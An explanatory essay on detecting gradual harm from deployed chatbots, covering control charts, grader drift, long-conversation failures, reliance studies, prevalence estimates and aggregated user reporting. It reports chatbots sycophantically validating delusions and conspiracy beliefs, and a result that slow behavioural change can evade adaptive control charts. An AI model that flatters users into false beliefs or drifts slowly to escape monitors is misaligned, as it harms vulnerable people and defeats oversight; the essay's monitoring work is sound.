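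The burn rate is the speed at which failures use the budget. At a burn rate of 1 the budget lasts exactly 30 days, and at 10 it lasts three. Google recommends paging an engineer when a service uses 2% of its monthly budget in one hour or 5% in six hours, and opening a ticket for the next working day when it uses 10% in three days. According to the chapter, a simple threshold works badly because an alert on every ten-minute period above the permitted error rate could go off 144 times a day while the service still met its objective.

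To use this for sycophancy, an organisation needs to set a tolerance in advance, which is the most harm it will accept. Suppose it accepts sycophancy in 6% of answers over 30 days. If it grades 30,000 answers in that time, its budget is 1,800 sycophantic answers. The ticket rule triggers when the three-day average exceeds 6%, which happens on day 12 in the example. The budget would run out on day 28, so the team has about two weeks to act.

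Google's rules for emergencies work less well here. The one-hour rule uses a burn rate of 14.4, so with a 6% allowance it would trigger only if the chatbot flattered users in 86% of its answers for an hour. The chapter warns about this problem for services with low targets. An organisation would need separate rules for a sudden failure such as the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

A burn-rate alert compares the current rate with the rate the organisation has agreed to accept, while a cumulative sum compares it with the previous normal rate. If sycophancy rose from 5% to 5.9% and stayed there, the cumulative sum would detect the increase, but the burn-rate alert would normally not fire.

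### Choosing the baseline

The cumulative sum in the example compares every day with the original 5%. Many monitoring systems instead compare each day with recent days. This is nearly useless for detecting a slow drift, although it seems sensible because products and users change.

If the operator compares each day's rate with the average of the previous seven days, the gap is always 0.4 points, because that average equals the rate four days earlier. The three-sigma limit is about 2.2 points. On day 100 the chatbot is sycophantic in 15% of its answers, three times the original rate, but the gap is still 0.4 points. Random variation would occasionally set off an alarm, but each alarm would look like a small blip compared with the week before.

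More generally, the average of the previous w days lags (w + 1)/2 days behind, so if the rate rises by d points a day, the gap settles at d(w + 1)/2. In the example, a window shorter than about six weeks never gives an alarm. A longer window can catch this drift but would miss a slower one.

| Rule | Rate rises 0.1 points a day | Rate rises 0.01 points a day |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum, k = 0.5, h = 5 | Day 12, at 6.2% | Day 61, at 5.6% |
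| Burn-rate ticket, 6% allowed | Day 12, at 6.2% | Day 102, at 6.0% |
| Three-sigma limit | Day 21, at 7.1% | Day 207, at 7.1% |
| Fixed threshold of 8% | Day 30 | Day 300 |
| Comparison with the previous week | Never | Never |

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems*, prove a related result for groups of AI agents that learn while in use. Their control chart has an adaptive baseline, because a fixed one would treat legitimate learning as a fault. They show that an adversary who changes an agent's behaviour slowly enough can escape detection by such a chart, and conclude that these systems need more than one control chart. The proof concerns deliberate attacks, but the arithmetic above does not depend on intention, so accidental drift can escape detection in the same way.

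A fixed baseline, however, goes out of date. If the operator launches the chatbot in a new country or adds a feature for long conversations, the old 5% may no longer be a fair comparison. One solution is to keep a fixed baseline alongside a recent one. The recent baseline catches sudden faults without repeating old alarms, and the fixed one shows how far the system has moved in total. When the operator replaces the fixed baseline, it should record the decision and the size of the change it is accepting. Otherwise a series of reasonable resets can hide gradual change, as a rolling average does.

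The baseline also defines only what is normal, so a flat chart is not reassuring if 5% was already too high, as it arguably was for the model that OpenAI restored in April 2025.

### False alarms

Any rule that catches small changes will sometimes raise an alarm because of random variation. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a cumulative sum that detects changes in both directions gives a false alarm once in 465 observations on average, compared with once in 370 for the three-sigma limit. With daily data, that is about one every fifteen months for a single behaviour, but an operator who charts twenty independent behaviours would get one roughly every 23 days.

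Raising h makes false alarms much rarer and delays detection only slightly. In the example, h = 8 delays the alarm from day 12 to day 14 and makes false alarms about twenty times less frequent. *AIM-CU*, a software tool for monitoring clinical AI, calculates the settings from the false-alarm rate the user will accept and estimates how long detection will then take.

These figures assume that the operator knows the baseline exactly. A baseline from a single week of 7,000 graded answers could easily be a quarter of a point too low. Ordinary days would then look slightly bad on the chart, and false alarms would come about every two months instead of every fifteen months. It is therefore worth measuring for longer before starting the chart, if the behaviour is stable in the meantime.

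Splitting the data makes some faults far easier to find but requires more charts. Suppose a bug like the one in Claude Code affects a tenth of sessions and doubles their rate of bad answers from 5% to 10%. The overall rate rises only to 5.5%, and the cumulative sum takes about 23 days to detect the change. A chart of the affected sessions alone detects it in about three days, even with only 100 answers a day. But it is hard to know in advance which sessions to chart separately. Before March 2026, few people at Anthropic would have had a reason to separate sessions that had been idle for an hour.

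Error rates are harder to interpret for products with few users. If a service gets ten requests an hour, one failure makes an hourly error rate of 10%. Google suggests combining related services or generating artificial requests. A chatbot operator can do the equivalent of the latter by sending a fixed set of test prompts every day. Because the prompts stay the same while users change, the operator can compare results over time. Google warns that artificial requests can succeed while real ones fail. For example, a daily test that never leaves a session idle would have missed Anthropic's bug.

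### When the grader or the users change

Somebody or something has to decide which answers are sycophantic. For 1,000 answers a day this is usually another language model, and its mistakes feed directly into the chart. If a grader catches 80% of sycophantic answers and wrongly flags 2% of the others, a true rate p gives a measured rate of:

0.8p + 0.02(1 − p)

When the true rate of sycophancy is 5%, the measured rate is 5.9%. If the share of non-sycophantic replies that the grader wrongly flags rises gradually from 2% to 3%, the measured rate reaches nearly 6.9% although the chatbot has not changed. True sycophancy would have to rise by about 1.2 points to produce the same increase. A grader that becomes more lenient lowers the measured rate and can hide a real rise.

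A partial solution in Kaplan's study is to use the same grader before and after a change. The grader's blind spots then mostly cancel out in the comparison, even if it is weaker than the model it grades. The grader's errors also added less noise than the models' own randomness. Scoring 600 replies a second time gave the same label 98.5% of the time, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better grader would have.

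An operator may not be able to keep the same grader for years, since suppliers update and retire models. Kaplan recommends storing every reply so that a better grader can score it later. An operator who has done this can have the old and new graders score the same stored replies, measure the difference in scores, and restart the chart from the corrected level.

Users' behaviour can change too. Suppose the chatbot is sycophantic in 12% of conversations about personal problems and 3% of all others. If the share of personal conversations rises from 22% to 33%, the overall rate rises from about 5% to about 6%. The model's behaviour in each kind of conversation has not changed, so rolling it back would not help. The operator can detect this by charting the two kinds separately, or by weighting the daily figures to a fixed mix.

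Such a rise still matters, because more people are getting flattering answers about their personal lives, where flattery probably does the most damage. The unweighted figure is therefore the better guide to how much harm the model may be doing, although the weighted figure is better for judging whether the model has changed.

### Trials on AI systems

Most of these methods come from manufacturing and software operations, and evidence from AI systems is thinner. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that operators should treat monitoring deployed models as a statistical process control problem. The paper lists what can shift after release, including prompts, users, retrieved documents, tools, the model and refusal rules. An operator would score each interaction and watch the scores for a change over time. Xie also notes that people adapt to earlier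 answers, which breaks the assumption behind many simple charts that interactions are independent. The paper sets out a research programme and reports no trial.

Medical imaging has a more direct test. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, applied a cumulative sum chart to a system that looks for breast cancer. When performance shifted by 1.5 standard deviations, the chart detected it within five days on average, with about 293 days between false alarms. They also showed that the method can work before anyone knows which patients have cancer. The study covered only abrupt shifts, which are easier to detect than gradual ones, and its system does one well-defined task.

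Results for conversation are less encouraging. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, had three language models track things such as budgets and stock levels over 100 turns. When the models could see the full conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns. Şenol then tested whether signals that can be measured without knowing the correct answers could give early warning, such as whether a reply contradicts itself or whether repeated replies resemble each other.

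The replies became more alike as accuracy collapsed, apparently because a model that has settled on a wrong figure keeps repeating it. Five kinds of detector, including the cumulative sum, gave no reliable early warning across the models. A single conversation also contained too little data to reveal any but a very large drop. The decline happened within single conversations rather than over months, but the results suggest that an operator should pool many conversations and grade some answers for correctness.

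Kaplan's experiments show that the choice of test can hide a change in behaviour. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, then asked it questions such as whether it would take more resources than its task needed. When three-quarters of the training answers were harmful, the share of good replies fell by about one point, which is within the noise. With the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off, the share fell by 30 points. In an earlier trial, the average score across seven traits barely changed, while the score for self-interest dropped by about 18 points.

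An operator who shortens a model's reasoning to save money could release a change that the usual tests had missed. Anthropic made a similar change when it reduced Claude Code's reasoning effort, though nothing suggests this exposed hidden harmful behaviour. Kaplan used two small open models and created the drift deliberately, so the size of the effect in commercial products is unknown.

Operators can also count signs of dissatisfaction, or run similar statistics on user reports. Scientific American describes a detector in Claude Code that searches users' messages for fixed patterns of frustrated language. It costs almost nothing to run and is meant to show whether frustration rises or falls between releases. This is a reasonable measure for a coding tool, because people get annoyed when their software breaks, but it would be a poor measure of sycophancy, because a chatbot that became steadily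 more flattering could lower the count.

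## Harm that builds up in users

A chatbot can harm someone over several months without its behaviour changing, and the operator's chart of that behaviour would then stay flat. Suppose 5% of its answers are sycophantic every day for half a year. A person who asks it five questions a week receives six or seven sycophantic answers in that time. A person who sends it thirty messages a day receives about 270, perhaps most of them about the same worry.

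Harm can build up because a long conversation weakens a model's safeguards, because a user comes to rely on the chatbot emotionally, or because the chatbot keeps agreeing with a false belief. There is good evidence that all three happen, but researchers know less about how often. They know even less about how much of heavy users' distress was caused by the chatbots.

### Long conversations

A chatbot processes the conversation so far before each reply. The model stays fixed but its input grows, so its three-hundredth reply can be quite different from its third.

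OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade in long ones. In its example, ChatGPT may correctly refer a user who mentions suicidal intent to a hotline at first, but many messages later may give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

*Lost in Delusion* (2026) reproduced this kind of failure with simulated users. It compared matched conversations in which a user became steadily more distressed, with and without delusions. When the user was only distressed, the models intervened more as the conversation went on. Delusions suppressed these interventions in the most dangerous phase, especially in two open models, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B. When open-source models validated a delusional user's feelings, 73% to 81% of those replies were unsafe,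 compared with 28% to 38% in the matched conversations without delusions. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, stayed safe but was more dismissive than GPT-5.5.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) simulated a slower decline, in which a user progressed from mild odd experiences to psychotic ideas. Several models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, treated the messages as signs of illness only after engaging with them at length. The researchers concluded that the harmful pattern emerged over the whole interaction and not in individual replies. A tester who graded the early replies one at a time might have found little wrong with them.

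Longer conversations do not weaken every model. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) used yes-or-no questions to test models in misleading conversations. As the conversations grew longer, one model became less accurate and less likely to admit that it did not know, while Phi-4 became more accurate. An operator therefore has to test its own model in long conversations.

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations it had chosen because they were likely to go wrong. Ordinary conversations should go better. But small failure rates add up for people who have many difficult conversations. If a model failed in one such conversation in twenty, and the failures were independent, someone who had twenty of them would have a 64% chance of at least one failure.

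### Growing reliance

Reliance on a chatbot can grow even as users enjoy it less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned five versions of one open model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They made these versions by adding or subtracting a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship.

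At the first session, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of conversations, which the researchers used as a measure of attachment, rose in all groups by about two points a week, and faster with the warm versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access.

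About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as an early sign of dependency. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person showed this pattern. Among those who also discussed personal topics, it was one for every 11. These participants were not addicts, and the measure relies on whether a few weekly ratings rose or fell, but the experiment still gives good evidence that a chatbot's manner can increase attachment. Attachment peaked with a moderately warm version, and the typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to that level.

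A warm model's appeal fades, so a short A/B test measures users' preferences when the model is most attractive and their attachment has barely begun to form.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people in the United States. They assigned participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and those with a chatbot discussed a personal topic with it every other day. Participants felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, more so than by the neutral one. The researchers erased the chat history after every session, so any change from week to week took place in the participants. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that giving a model access to earlier chats made little difference to most outcomes.

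By the end of the study, participants who used the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with other people. The difference is small, but it suggests that counting a person's social contacts would miss an early effect of flattery.

### Repeated agreement with false beliefs

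*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of agreement in real conversations, examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for what it calls disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's own value judgements with the chatbot's, or lead the user to act against their own values. To protect privacy, one Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, a stronger one rated the rest from none to severe, and the researchers read only summaries of groups of similar conversations.

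The most common severe category was potential to distort reality, which occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software development.

Most groups of conversations that could distort users' view of reality escalated through repeated agreement from Claude. In one group, Claude used words such as "CONFIRMED" to tell users, over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, that they were right to believe in plots against them. Users cited each confirmation as proof and added to the story.

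The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude wrote. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. These figures are probably too low, because a user who never realises the mistake, or never returns to mention it, leaves no sign.

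The rates of severe cases depend on where the rater draws the line. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one severity level of human ratings, which supports the general picture but leaves room for error between "moderate" and "severe". They studied single conversations, so they could not tell whether one person had returned with the same belief for six months. In a separate analysis of conversations that users had given feedback on, they found that disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not determine whether Claude, its users or the kind of user who gives feedback had changed.

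A model's agreement can harm a user even when each reply looks harmless. *AI Psychosis* (2026) examines how delusion-related language develops over many turns and concludes that such replies can together reinforce delusions. Giving the model a signal about the state of the conversation reduced the effect.

Reports from people who believe a chatbot harmed them, or from their families, show what severe cases look like. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 such accounts, which a support group, the Human Line Project, had collected through a web form. Clinicians found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the belief. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious. Of all 185 accounts, more than half mentioned social isolation, a third mentioned the breakdown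 of a relationship, and four mentioned a death by suicide.

People who had gone through the episode were much less likely than relatives and friends to describe a loss of insight, which makes sense because losing insight makes the loss hard to notice. They were also less likely to date the start of the harm (33 of 95 did, compared with 53 of 90 relatives and other observers). Among accounts that gave the length of chatbot use, the median was 12 months. An incident team would have trouble reconstructing a timeline from accounts like these.

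The dates people did give cluster between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o and introduced memory across chats, but chatbot use was also growing quickly. Morrin and colleagues treat the cluster as a signal to investigate, because only people who wanted to report harm had filled in the form.

### What the prevalence figures count

OpenAI has the best view of how common the signs of distress are among ChatGPT's users. In October 2025 it published these estimates:

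| Sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit indicators) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators, including suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. The categories overlap, and OpenAI warned that the estimates could change significantly as its methods improved.

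A weekly share does not measure how long users' problems last. The roughly half a million users with possible signs of psychosis or mania could be the same people every week for a year, which would mean that a relatively small group has a lasting illness. If they were different people every week, as many as 3.6% of users would show such signs at some point in the year, which would mean that a very large group has brief episodes or that the detection system makes many mistakes. To tell which is true, OpenAI would have to count new cases separately and measure how long each one lasts.

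OpenAI's 0.07% and the 0.076% for Claude measure different things. OpenAI counted people who showed signs of illness, regardless of how ChatGPT replied. Sharma, McCain and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude's behaviour could have distorted somebody's beliefs, whether or not the person was ill.

### Rare signs and false alarms

Because these signs are rare, even a very accurate classifier can produce more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a system screens a million users, of whom 700 (0.07%) really show signs of psychosis or mania. Its sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of other users it correctly leaves alone, is 99.9%. Then:

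true flags = 700 × 0.90 = 630

false flags = 999,300 × 0.001 ≈ 999

About 61% of the flags are wrong, and the system misses 70 people who need help. These error rates are invented, but OpenAI describes the same problem in its own estimates and says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases.

The errors also distort the count. The system flags 0.163% of users, more than twice the true share. If the operator knows the error rates, it can correct for them:

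true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, this gives 0.07%. But the result is very sensitive to the specificity. If the real specificity were 99.95%, the system would flag about 0.113% of users, and an operator who still assumed 99.9% would estimate a share of 0.014%, a fifth of the true one. An operator would need to check a very large number of ordinary users by hand to know the specificity this precisely.

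A drifting classifier distorts trends, as a drifting sycophancy grader does. If specificity slipped from 99.9% to 99.89%, an operator still using the old figure would see an apparent 16% rise in real cases.

The calculation also assumes that someone can tell which cases are real. In OpenAI's work, clinicians who rated whether ChatGPT's replies in difficult conversations were desirable agreed on 71% to 77% of ratings. Two people tossing coins would agree on half. The clinicians were not diagnosing users, so the figure is not the error rate of the prevalence estimates. But diagnosis from text is hard too. In Morrin and colleagues' study, paired clinicians initially agreed in 71% of cases on whether an account described delusions.

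An operator can learn more from uncertain flags by following the same person over time. If false flags were random, the system would flag about 567 of the 700 real cases in each of two separate weeks, provided they were still unwell, but only about one of the 999,300 other users. Real errors are less random, since a novelist writing about a paranoid character might well trigger the classifier in both weeks. Still, a pattern over several weeks is usually better evidence than any one message.

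A lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user, partly concerns harm that allegedly built up over months. In their *First Amended Complaint*, his family allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but that its systems never stopped a conversation. They say the flags grew from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, when he died. They also say that only 23 flags had a confidence score above 90%, and about half scored 50% or less. For much of that time, a rule that looked for a single high-confidence flag would have found few, while a weekly count of his flags would have risen sharply.

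OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT did not cause the teenager's death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for years before using it. In a public statement, OpenAI (2025) added that the family's original complaint quoted his chats selectively. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reports that several families' suits over deaths were before a San Francisco court in December 2026.

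Even if the family's numbers are right, nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other users show a similar rise without coming to harm. An operator would need that number to judge how useful the pattern is as a warning.

### Whether chatbots cause the distress

None of these counts can establish cause, because people in distress may turn to chatbots more. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people and found that those who used AI daily had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. In the raw figures, 32% of daily users were at least moderately depressed, compared with 26% of everyone else. Depressed respondents were also more likely to use AI daily (about 12.5%, compared with just under 10% of the others). Perlis and colleagues say their results fit equally well with AI use leading to depression or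 depression leading to AI use, and also fit neither causing the other.

Following people over time helps somewhat. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship later and to disclose more to them. Continued heavy engagement was associated with less time spent with other people, which was in turn associated with lower well-being.

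The associations were small. Intensive use was associated, through reduced contact with people, with well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return, and those who dropped out may have been the ones who had recovered or the ones who were worst off. Zhang and colleagues also measured later chatbot use, social contact and well-being in the same survey, so they could not tell which came first.

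The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a longitudinal study in which anxiety and depression in Chinese adolescents predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. Poor mental health could lead to dependence in some people and result from it in others, or both could happen in the same person at different times.

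A randomised trial avoids this problem, but only for what it randomises. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers from MIT and OpenAI. The researchers assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Participants had to use it for at least five minutes a day.

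The best-known result in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) is that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for how they started. But participants chose how long to talk, so the trial does not show that extra minutes caused the loneliness. The two research questions that the team registered in advance were about voice and topic, and the results on those were mixed. Voice users did slightly better than text users at the same level of use, though the advantage shrank with heavy use. People who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent.

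On average, loneliness fell a little over the four weeks, and so did time with other people. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out the holidays or the season as the reason. Participants used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day on average, so the trial offers little information about people who talk to one for hours.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, took the opposite approach and paid 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. They used software to block more than 30 services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. This effect is small, leaving a typical person in that group less lonely than about 54% of the other group. Participants also met more people in person. A difference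 in loneliness remained two weeks after the experiment ended, although only 442 people answered the follow-up survey.

The trial is the best evidence so far that ordinary use of a general chatbot can make people a little lonelier. Its participants used AI mostly for work and practical tasks, and some said that without it they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. If people became lonelier because they asked AI for help instead of other people, an operator could check every message in the logs and find nothing wrong.

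Reductions in loneliness were larger among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer but did not depend on daily minutes of use, as one would expect if the effect builds up over months. This is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers could not assign account age, and early adopters may differ in other ways. Participants also knew whether they had given up AI. The trial found no effect on their emotional state.

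Other trials have found benefits. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, a three-week trial, found that both ChatGPT and a therapy chatbot reduced depressive symptoms compared with no treatment. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a multi-institution trial, found that loneliness fell faster over a semester among students who used a purpose-built AI tool than among those who did not. These results are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues, because a few weeks with a tool designed to help may do people good, while months of using a general assistant in place of other people may do them slight harm. Kirk and colleagues found that four weeks with a warm chatbot did not improve emotional or social health more than four weeks with a cold one.

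All of these trials measured averages, which hide rare, severe harm. At a prevalence of 0.07%, a trial with 625 people would include, on average, less than one person with signs of psychosis or mania. Kirk and colleagues' trial, more than three times as large, would include one or two. Even if chatbots doubled the rate of psychosis, neither trial would have had a realistic chance of detecting the increase.

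The evidence on psychosis comes mostly from individual cases, which often have other possible causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. Drugs had induced the episode, so the chatbot may have made it worse without starting it. A recent review, *The Parallel Consultation*, concludes that the existing evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis, though that evidence doesn't rule it out either.

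An operator could get closer to an answer than outside researchers can. It could randomly assign users to two versions of a model, keep each person on the same version for months, and compare how often signs of psychosis appear. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.07% to 0.084%, it would need about 620,000 people in each group if its classifier were perfect, and about 1.7 million with the error rates in the example above. That is far more people than any university could enroll, but well under 1% of ChatGPT's users. The test would only compare the two versions, so it would not show how the same people would have fared with no chatbot.

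## Finding a pattern in scattered reports

Outsiders cannot run an experiment on that scale, but they can collect people's accounts of what has happened to them. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the companies behind AI systems may be unable to detect harms with diffuse effects, so finding them depends on reports from the people affected. Automated monitoring has gaps even for ordinary faults. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

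A single report rarely proves that an AI system is at fault. Someone who writes that a chatbot talked them into cutting off a relative may have had one unlucky conversation, or may have wanted to do it anyway. Aggregated reporting means collecting many reports about one system and analysing them together to find faults that no single report proves.

### Reports about one system

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) set out what such a scheme needs in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. People who use a particular system or are affected by it report specific experiences with it. An administrator pools the reports over time to work out how the system behaves. The administrator acts on certain results, for example by rolling back a model or warning the public.

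It is easy to collect reports without acting on the patterns in them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau takes complaints about banks and passes each one to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Academics have found worrying trends by analysing these complaints together, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from the pooled data. In contrast, staff at the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which two US health agencies run, look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, and a high rate leads to further investigation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends adverse event reporting for AI and lists VAERS among its precedents.

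The administrator can be the company that makes the system, an organisation that uses it, such as a hospital, or an outsider, such as a regulator or charity. The company has the logs and can fix the fault, but it can also ignore the results or keep them private. An outsider can publish what it finds and apply pressure, but it sees little beyond the reports. As of June 2026, Dai, Raji and colleagues knew of no public scheme of this kind for AI in mainstream use, so the evidence for the idea comes mostly from vaccines, lending, one hospital system and social media.

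### Databases of news events

Several public databases record AI incidents, but they weren't built to find patterns in one system's behavior. The AI Incident Database and a similar repository, AIAAIC, draw mainly on news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). Because their entries cover AI systems of every kind, they show what kinds of things go wrong but are little help in understanding how one chatbot behaves. AIAAIC also defines an incident as a "sudden" event that becomes public, which excludes gradual failures.

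*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents, some of which had no clear dates. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families. The database's editors could not tell when officials had introduced the faulty components, or when the harm ended, since some children had gone into foster care. They also had to choose between one entry for the whole scandal and one for each family.

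Another problem is that a fault in a popular product can affect thousands of people in much the same way. The editors proposed recording these cases as "variants" of a known incident, and *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that would link new reports to existing entries. These methods help when each case can be recognised individually. Paeth and colleagues found aggregate harms harder to handle, because their effects are "potentially unobservable at the individual level". One entry concerns YouTube, which reportedly recommended more election fraud content to people who already doubted the election. It is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed. The editors record such incidents but say they are perhaps the hardest to analyse or compare with others.

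Counting entries can therefore give strange results. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, covering two people, and twelve for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Almost all the increase in cases came from two entries that summarised a whole problem, one of them based on OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. In a second database, run by the OECD, removing duplicates and summaries reduced 77 matches for 2025 to three cases.

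Mengesha and colleagues then turned to surveys, traffic figures and OpenAI's published rates. They estimated that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million and 4 million of them, respectively. The number of bad responses rose, but their share fell from about 60% to about 33%. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbot, and OpenAI measured its failure rates on deliberately difficult conversations. Still, they show why a count of incidents cannot distinguish a more harmful product from a more popular one. Chen, Chhun and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, likewise conclude that incident databases cannot measure risk without data on how widely people use the systems and how often they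 report problems.

### Comparing shares of reports with shares of users

An administrator who receives reports about one system knows who complained but not who was harmed and stayed silent. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, partly get around this problem by comparing each group's share of reports with its share of users. If a group makes up 10% of users but 30% of reports, the difference needs explaining.

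Their test flags a group G when:

share of reports from G > β × share of users in G

The administrator chooses β, the excess it considers worth flagging. A group can be any set of people or uses that the administrator can identify, such as women over 65 or everyone who received a particular batch of a medicine. For a chatbot, a group could be everyone on a certain model version or every conversation longer than 50 messages.

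A group can send too many reports because it suffers more harm or because its members complain more readily. To separate the two, the administrator has to assume a limit on how much reporting varies. Let b be the most by which any group's number of reports per harmed person exceeds the average. Then:

risk in G ÷ average risk ≥ β / b

Dai, Gradu and colleagues give an example in which no group over-reports by more than 25%, so b = 1.25, and the test finds an excess of 1.75 for one group. That group's risk is then at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. Suppose the group has 10% of the users and sends 17.5% of the reports. Even if its members file 25% more reports per harmed person than the average for all users, they still account for 14% of the harm.

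The conclusion depends on the assumed value of b, which the data cannot confirm. If b were 1.75, the same reports would be compatible with no extra risk.

### Checking after every report

Reports arrive one at a time, and an administrator would like to act as soon as the pattern is clear. But rerunning an ordinary statistical test after every new report is a mistake. A test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time has that rate only if it is run once. Each rerun adds another chance of mistaking random variation for a pattern, so a false alarm eventually becomes almost certain.

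Dai, Gradu and colleagues avoid this with a method that works like a series of bets. For each group, the administrator keeps a running score ω, which starts at zero and changes with every report:

ω(t) = ω(t−1) + ln(1 + λ(t) × (x(t) − βμ))

Here x(t) is 1 if report number t comes from the group and 0 if it does not, μ is the group's share of users, and λ(t) is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. A formula sets λ from the earlier reports, raising it when bets on the group have been winning and lowering it when they have been losing. The administrator flags the group when its score reaches a fixed threshold:

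ln(number of groups / α)

where α is the chance of a false alarm that the administrator will accept across all groups.

One bug in Claude Code affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose such sessions are 10% of all sessions and Anthropic tests for an excess of β = 2, so that βμ = 0.2. It tests ten groups and accepts a 10% chance of any false alarm across them, so the threshold is ln(100), or about 4.6.

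The score works like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and, for simplicity, always makes the largest bet. Each report from an idle session multiplies the money by 1.8, and each report from any other session multiplies it by 0.8. The threshold corresponds to £100. If 20% of reports come from idle sessions, the bet is fair, because 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. If the share is lower, the gambler loses money on average.

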